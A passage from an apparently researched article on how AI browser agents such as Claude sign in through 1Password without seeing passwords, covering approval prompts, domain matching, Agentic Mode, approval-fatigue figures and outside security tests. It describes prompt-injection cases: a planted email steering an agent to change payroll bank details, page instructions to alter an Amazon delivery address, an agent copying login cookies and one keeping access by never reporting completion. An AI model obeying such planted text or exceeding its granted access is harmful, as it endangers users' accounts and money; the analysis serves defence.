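The figure of three also assumes that the agent can't reach the remaining 197 items any other way. Proton suggests that an agent use a separate session folder so that it doesn't overwrite an existing login on the same computer. An agent with permission to run any command might use the owner's login instead of its own token. It might also take over accounts already open in the browser. In another of Okta's tests, Kirk and Daly saw an agent agree to copy login cookies from one browser to another, but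 technical problems stopped it. To keep the agent to three items, the user should run it on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, where nobody has unlocked the full vault.

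## Approving each login while hiding the password from the agent

An agent with an access token can leak any password the token covers. 1Password for Claude, which 1Password and Anthropic launched on 16 July 2026, lets Claude use a password without reading it. Claude requests a login, and the user must approve each request in a separate application. 1Password then autofills the login only if the website's address matches the saved one.

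According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the product is in beta for paying Claude customers on Macs. It handles usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but not payment cards or saved personal details, so an agent on a fraudulent shopping site, like the one in SCAM that offered a cheap vacuum cleaner, could not get the user's card number through it.

### From pairing to approval

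1Password suggests that users try the product by asking Claude to sign in to Amazon and check their latest order. The user must first pair the 1Password and Claude desktop apps. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature, which lets macOS verify who published the app and that nobody has altered it. The app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners and come from Anthropic's verified developer account. The user then confirms the pairing. This is a stronger check than the ones Infantino and colleagues defeated in other password managers.

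Pairing alone doesn't release items. For each new task session, the Claude app supplies an identifier and 1Password issues cryptographic keys tied to it. Claude must use these keys to prove that a request belongs to that session. Another browser extension therefore can't simply claim to be Claude, and one session can't use logins that the user approved for another. 1Password still relies on the Claude app to label its sessions correctly.

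When Claude reaches Amazon's login page, it sends 1Password the site's name and, optionally, a short reason. 1Password treats the whole request as an unverified claim. It uses the request to look for matching items and displays it as plain text, so the wording can't imitate 1Password's buttons or release credentials by itself.

The 1Password desktop app shows the user the request with a matching item already selected. She can approve it, choose a different item, add others or refuse, and confirms her choice with a fingerprint. Claude works in the browser and can't press a button in this window. A fingerprint would be harder to fake, even for an agent that controlled the whole desktop, than the key presses Infantino and colleagues used to approve a command-line prompt.

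9to5Mac (2026) reports that 1Password can arrange access to several websites during the same task, so Claude doesn't have to stop for each new login. But a user who approves the airline, hotel and car hire logins together may not look closely at a fourth item in the list.

### From the encrypted transfer to the cleared form

After approval, the desktop app sends the chosen item to 1Password's browser extension through a relay on the same Mac. The app and the extension verify each other and encrypt everything they send each other, so the relay can't read or alter it. The extension never writes the item to disk and holds it in memory encrypted with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering.

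Claude can now see the item's title, its username or email address, and the websites saved with it. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* says that agents never receive the username, but 1Password's own description contradicts this for Claude.

Claude then asks the extension to fill in the login. The extension compares the page's address with the one saved in the item, as it would for a person, and enters the values only if the addresses match. Claude stops reading the page in the meantime, which addresses the weakness that Shapira and colleagues exploited to steal a masked Facebook password.

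During the pause, 1Password also submits the form and checks whether the submission went through. If it did, the password is no longer on the page when Claude looks again. If it failed, 1Password clears every field it filled, then tells Claude.

| Stage | What 1Password does | What Claude can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing and new session | Verifies the Claude app and issues session keys | No items |
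| Request | Finds matching items and asks the user | Its own request |
| Approval | Sends the chosen items to the extension | Title, username and saved websites of each approved item |
| Fill and submission | Enters the login and submits the form | Nothing, because it has stopped reading the page |
| Result | Clears the form if submission failed | Success or failure |
| After sign-in | Nothing more | Whatever the account displays |

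1Password doesn't describe any way to force the pause, which presumably depends on Anthropic's software. A fault in that software could expose the password while it is in the form, even if 1Password worked correctly.

The extension keeps an approved item until Claude reports that the task is complete, the user closes the browser, or nine hours pass. Claude can probably use the item again during that time without another prompt, since there would otherwise be little reason to keep it. A steered agent could prolong its access by never reporting that it had finished, but it would gain little because the item fills only on its own website and any other item requires a new approval. 1Password also records each release in the account's usage history, where the user can look for logins that didn't belong to the task.

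### Why Agentic Mode removes 1Password's own buttons

The approval prompt would be of little use if Claude could click the ordinary autofill menu instead. The extension can't determine from a click alone whether a person or an agent made it.

1Password added Agentic Mode, which removes the extension's suggestions, offers to save passwords and notifications from the tab that the agent controls. An agent in that tab can then use 1Password only by requesting approval. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) says that the mode starts when a compatible agent takes over the browser, even if the user has never connected that agent to 1Password. It says the mode supports agents other than Claude but doesn't name them. The extension would presumably leave its suggestions and other prompts visible to an agent it doesn't recognise.

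The mode can inconvenience the user. According to 1Password's setup guide, she can't use the extension or fill in logins on other websites while Claude is in control, and has to close Claude's tab group to regain access. The guide may overstate the restriction, because the company's security article limits the mode to the agent's own tab. If the guide is right, a user who needs to log in to her bank while Claude is shopping may copy the password by hand and lose the protection of domain matching.

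In the longer Comet attack, Agentic Mode would have blocked the step where Comet had the extension fill in the current password, if the extension recognised Comet. It would not have stopped Comet from reading an item in a web vault that was already open, because Comet could do that using only the website's own controls.

### Requesting the login for 1Password's own website

The most valuable login an agent could request is the one for 1Password itself, since the website can display every item in the vault as text. 1Password mentions no exception for this login in its description of the integration. If the user has saved her 1Password login with the company's web address, it seems that the item would match the page, she would see a prompt, and her approval would sign Claude in.

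Many users probably have a suitable item in their vault, because 1Password creates one at sign-up. Approving that single item could expose all the others, since Claude could then open them one by one and reveal their passwords, as Comet did.

Neither company reports trying this, and the extension may refuse such a request for reasons they haven't published. A rule against filling 1Password's own login form in a tab that an agent controls would remove the doubt. It would inconvenience users little, because few tasks require an agent to browse the vault. Until 1Password confirms such a rule, a cautious user can delete the web address from her saved 1Password login, so that no page matches it, and refuse any request that names 1Password.

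Hiding the autofill menu would not by itself prevent automatic sign-in, which relies on a message between the login page and the extension. The setup guide says the user can't sign in to other websites during Agentic Mode, which might mean that the extension blocks this message too, but 1Password's advisory on the feature doesn't mention agents. 1Password had switched automatic sign-in off by late July 2026, so this uncertainty matters mainly if the feature returns.

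A breach in November 2026 could make a false request about 1Password more convincing. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) reports that an attacker copied source code and the names and email addresses of some customers. According to 1Password, the attacker never had access to vault contents or the keys that protect them. But anyone with the stolen addresses can email people they know use 1Password. The company warned customers about unexpected messages that mention invitations or account recovery. An agent that sorts a user's email would read those messages too, and a user who has heard about the breach may find it reasonable when the agent asks to check her 1Password account.

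### 1Password for Agents

On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the design to agents from other companies. An agent that reaches a login form identifies itself to 1Password with its own digital key. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and approves or denies the request on her own device. If she approves, 1Password fills in the form without sending the password to the agent. After the website accepts the login, 1Password removes the password from the page.

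The announcement named many agents, but press reports differ on how many already worked. Engadget wrote that the platform already worked with all the main partners, while the 1Password product page listed only Muse and Grok Bot as rolling out "over the coming days".

| Agent | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|
| Claude, through 1Password for Claude | Available on Macs since July, in beta |
| Meta's Muse | Due within days |
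| Grok Bot | Due within days |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots | Coming soon |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | Coming soon |
| Town's Townie | Coming soon, on the web and iOS |
| Browser Use, Perplexity and others | Planned |

The new integrations are for individual and family customers and cost nothing extra. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* adds that accounts hosted on 1Password's European and Canadian domains don't qualify. According to Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026), this exclusion applies for the time being.

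1Password's Claude integration requires a new approval for every new session. For other agents on the general platform, 1Password says that the frequency of approval requests may vary by integration. An agent that needed approval only once would have something close to a standing permission, like the "always allow" setting that let an OpenClaw agent hand over a Wi-Fi password in Okta's test.

The browser may also run somewhere other than the user's computer. In 1Password for Claude, the password goes from one program to another on the user's Mac and then to the website. When an agent browses from a company's servers, the password has to reach those servers. 1Password already had a product for such agents, which its *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (2025) announced in early access for Browserbase, a provider of remote browsers. According to a developer's blog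 post, *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, 1Password's extension runs inside the remote browser, and the user's desktop app sends it the approved login through an encrypted channel. The model still doesn't see the password, but the user also has to trust the company that operates the remote machine.

### Codex and Browser Use

1Password's server for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also hides secrets from the model, but it supplies them to programs instead of filling in a form in the user's browser. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes a demonstration in which Codex built an online bookshop that took payments through Stripe. The user stored the Stripe key in 1Password, and Codex wrote code that contained only a placeholder. 1Password passes the real key to the running program after the user authenticates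 or approves, and the key is available only for that run or session.

This keeps the key out of the conversation and the source code, but Codex may have written the program that receives it. If an attacker steers Codex, the program could presumably send the key elsewhere once it starts. An ordinary program has no login page, so 1Password has no address to check. The user's approval would protect the key only if she knew what the program did.

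Bitwarden's Agent Access has a similar limit. The user approves each item on her own device, but the program that receives the value must then keep it from the model.

Browser Use, the open-source agent in Shapira and colleagues' tests, enters passwords into web forms without asking anyone first. The developer gives the software a list of secrets, each tied to a domain. The model receives only a name for each secret, and the software replaces the name with the real value after the model decides what to type. The blog post also recommends restricting the browser to permitted sites and turning off the model's screenshots, because an image of a filled form could show it the password.

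| System | Destination of the secret | Limit on the destination | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | A login form | The website saved with the item | The user approves each item for a session |
| 1Password's server for Codex | A running program | The program the user authorised | The user authenticates or approves before the run |
| Browser Use | A login form | The domain the developer set | None at login |

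Unlike 1Password for Claude, Browser Use can handle jobs that run while nobody is watching. But an agent steered by an attacker can log in to any site on the developer's list at any time. The developer's script also has to hold the passwords in readable form, so anyone who gains access to the script can read them.

### When the website is real but the purpose is the attacker's

Domain matching would protect a user of 1Password for Claude from the fake Microsoft login in SCAM. The user could search for her Microsoft login in the approval window and select it, but the extension would refuse to enter it on that page.

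An attacker who controls a neglected subdomain of the real site might still get around this protection and receive the login. The setup guide also tells users that if 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, they should edit the item until its saved address matches the login page. That is good advice on the real site, but on a phishing page it would remove the only check that was working. An agent that had mistaken the page for the real one might even report the missing login as a fault for the user to fix.

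An attack that uses a genuine website is harder to catch. Suppose the user asks Claude to sort her morning mail, and one message contains hidden instructions to open her payroll account and change the bank details for her salary. Claude requests the payroll login, and the approval prompt displays its reason, that a message about payroll needs attention. The website is genuine, the item is correct and the reason is roughly true. 1Password can verify that the request came from Claude, and the fingerprint shows that the user approved it, but neither reveals that a stranger's email led to the request. The displayed reason may not reveal it either, because Claude wrote it while under the email's influence.

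Some attacks don't require the agent to make a suspicious request. A user might sensibly approve an Amazon login so that Claude can check an order, but Claude could then encounter instructions on a page inside the account to change the delivery address. Zenity's demonstration against Atlas involved much the same action in an Amazon account that was already open.

The attacker may not need to plant instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from supplying false data, such as a wrong value in a financial transaction. If someone had replaced the account number on an invoice, an agent that signs in to a bank to pay it could follow its user's request exactly and still pay a criminal.

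The browser can also stay signed in to the website after the approval ends. 1Password discards its copy of the password when the session ends, but websites commonly use cookies to keep a browser signed in, and 1Password doesn't describe signing the user out. A steered agent could then use the Amazon account during a later task without asking for approval again. The developer's blog post suggests giving Claude a separate browser profile that starts with no open accounts. To keep it that way, the user would have to sign out or clear the profile's cookies after each task.

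1Password is open about much of this. It lists four risks that it accepts:

- An attacker who can already run programs as the user on the Mac can interfere with the protections.
- A compromised Claude app could send requests of its own, although the user would still have to approve each release.
- Once 1Password submits a login, the website and any script on the page have the password.
- After sign-in, the agent's behaviour depends on Anthropic's safeguards, because 1Password's guarantees end there.

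The last entry covers the changed delivery address. None of the four covers the payroll request, where the user approves a login for the attacker's purpose. Approval appears in the list only as a safeguard against the other risks, so the list is based on the assumption that the user will notice a bad request.

In the October announcement, 1Password's chief product officer, Aashish Tripathi, said an agent should work "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". The product avoids giving the agent a password it could keep. But while the agent is logged in, it can do most of what the customer can, and a transfer or a changed password may be hard to reverse after its access ends.

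The website may not catch the misuse either. UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access* cites an Axios report that American banks have begun to detect agents in customers' accounts and often can't tell whether the customer asked for the activity. The developer's blog post recommends against using these products with bank accounts unless the agent waits for confirmation before moving money. That second confirmation would have to show the recipient and the amount, because a request to use the bank login contains neither.

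### How often people approve harmful requests

The design depends on the user reading each prompt. People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. No published figures seem to exist for prompts that release passwords, but Anthropic has measured approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask before running most commands.

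Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence about security. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

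Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Someone who sees the name of her bank may look more carefully. She would also see far fewer prompts, since 1Password prompts users about logins, while Claude Code could prompt them dozens or hundreds of times a day. The type of question also seems to matter. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of the individual permission requests.

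An attacker can also try more than once. If the user approves each malicious request with probability a, she refuses it with probability 1 − a. If her decisions are independent, she refuses all n requests with probability (1 − a)^n, so the probability of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If a user approves 5% of malicious requests and each decision is independent, the probability of approving at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. After 20 requests, it would be about 64%.

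The 5% is only an illustration. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, an attacker who made two requests would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one approved. The true rate for password prompts could lie almost anywhere between 5% and 86%, and it surely depends on how well the request fits the task.

The responses are probably not independent, because the same person answers every request. Suppose the 5% average came from a group in which one user in 20 approved everything and the others approved nothing. Ten requests would then succeed only against that one user in 20, so the probability would still be 5%. Real differences between users are less extreme, but they also lower the probability below 40%.

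A refusal can also affect the next decision. A user who turns down a strange request for her bank login may become suspicious and stop the task, which would leave the attacker with one attempt instead of ten. Fatigue has the opposite effect, making her more likely to approve each new request. If the approval rate started at 5% and rose by one percentage point with each request, the probability of at least one approval in ten requests would be about 63%. The drop in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% of dangerous commands caught to 5%, suggests that fatigue is real, though the prompts before the dangerous one were ordinary. An attacker could exploit this with a single malicious request at the end of a long task.

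1Password could prompt users less often by letting each approval cover more, but each mistaken approval would then expose more too. It could instead highlight unusual requests, such as one for a payroll login during an email task. To identify them, 1Password would have to learn what the user had asked for without relying on the agent's stated reason.

Anthropic is moving away from approval prompts for other actions. On 22 October, the day 1Password announced its new platform, Anthropic said that most Claude apps would soon use the automated check by default for individual and team plans. In the experiment, that check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Approving the login may be the last decision a user of one of those apps makes before the agent acts in her account.

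### What outsiders have tested

Neither 1Password nor Anthropic cites an independent test of 1Password for Claude, and the press reports on 1Password for Agents don't mention one either. The claim that the password is hidden from Claude therefore rests on the two companies' descriptions. Outside researchers have tested Claude and its browser extension, and some of their results are relevant to the design.

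*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July study in which the company Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could forge a user's click and make Claude run one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. The attack relied on the permissions of an extension the user had installed. If Claude was set to act without asking, the user saw nothing. An extension that forges clicks could not send 1Password a valid request itself, because it lacks the session keys. But if it could steer Claude to a login page, 1Password would receive a genuine request from Claude and show the user a genuine prompt.

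A commentary in SC Media describes BragJack, an attack that the researcher Gal Weizman demonstrated against Claude's extension, Comet, Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon. A malicious extension changed the messages that pass between the model and the part of the agent that reads and clicks on pages. Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaw in their browsers. Weizman didn't test 1Password, but he attacked the kind of component that is supposed to stop reading while 1Password fills in a password. An attacker who controlled that component might be able to keep it reading.

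Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how easily web content can steer Claude, and the results were more encouraging. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks that would have led to data theft, fraud or credential phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when the automated check was on. With only 72 distinct scenarios, the true success rate on new ones could plausibly be as high as about 4%. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Adapted attacks might do better, as the adapted emails in *AgentPhishing* did.

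The Trajectory Labs test used Claude Code with a simple browser connection, without Anthropic's extension or a password manager. A test of 1Password for Claude would need a real vault, an attacker who had read the product's documentation, and users who didn't know the experiment was about their approvals.
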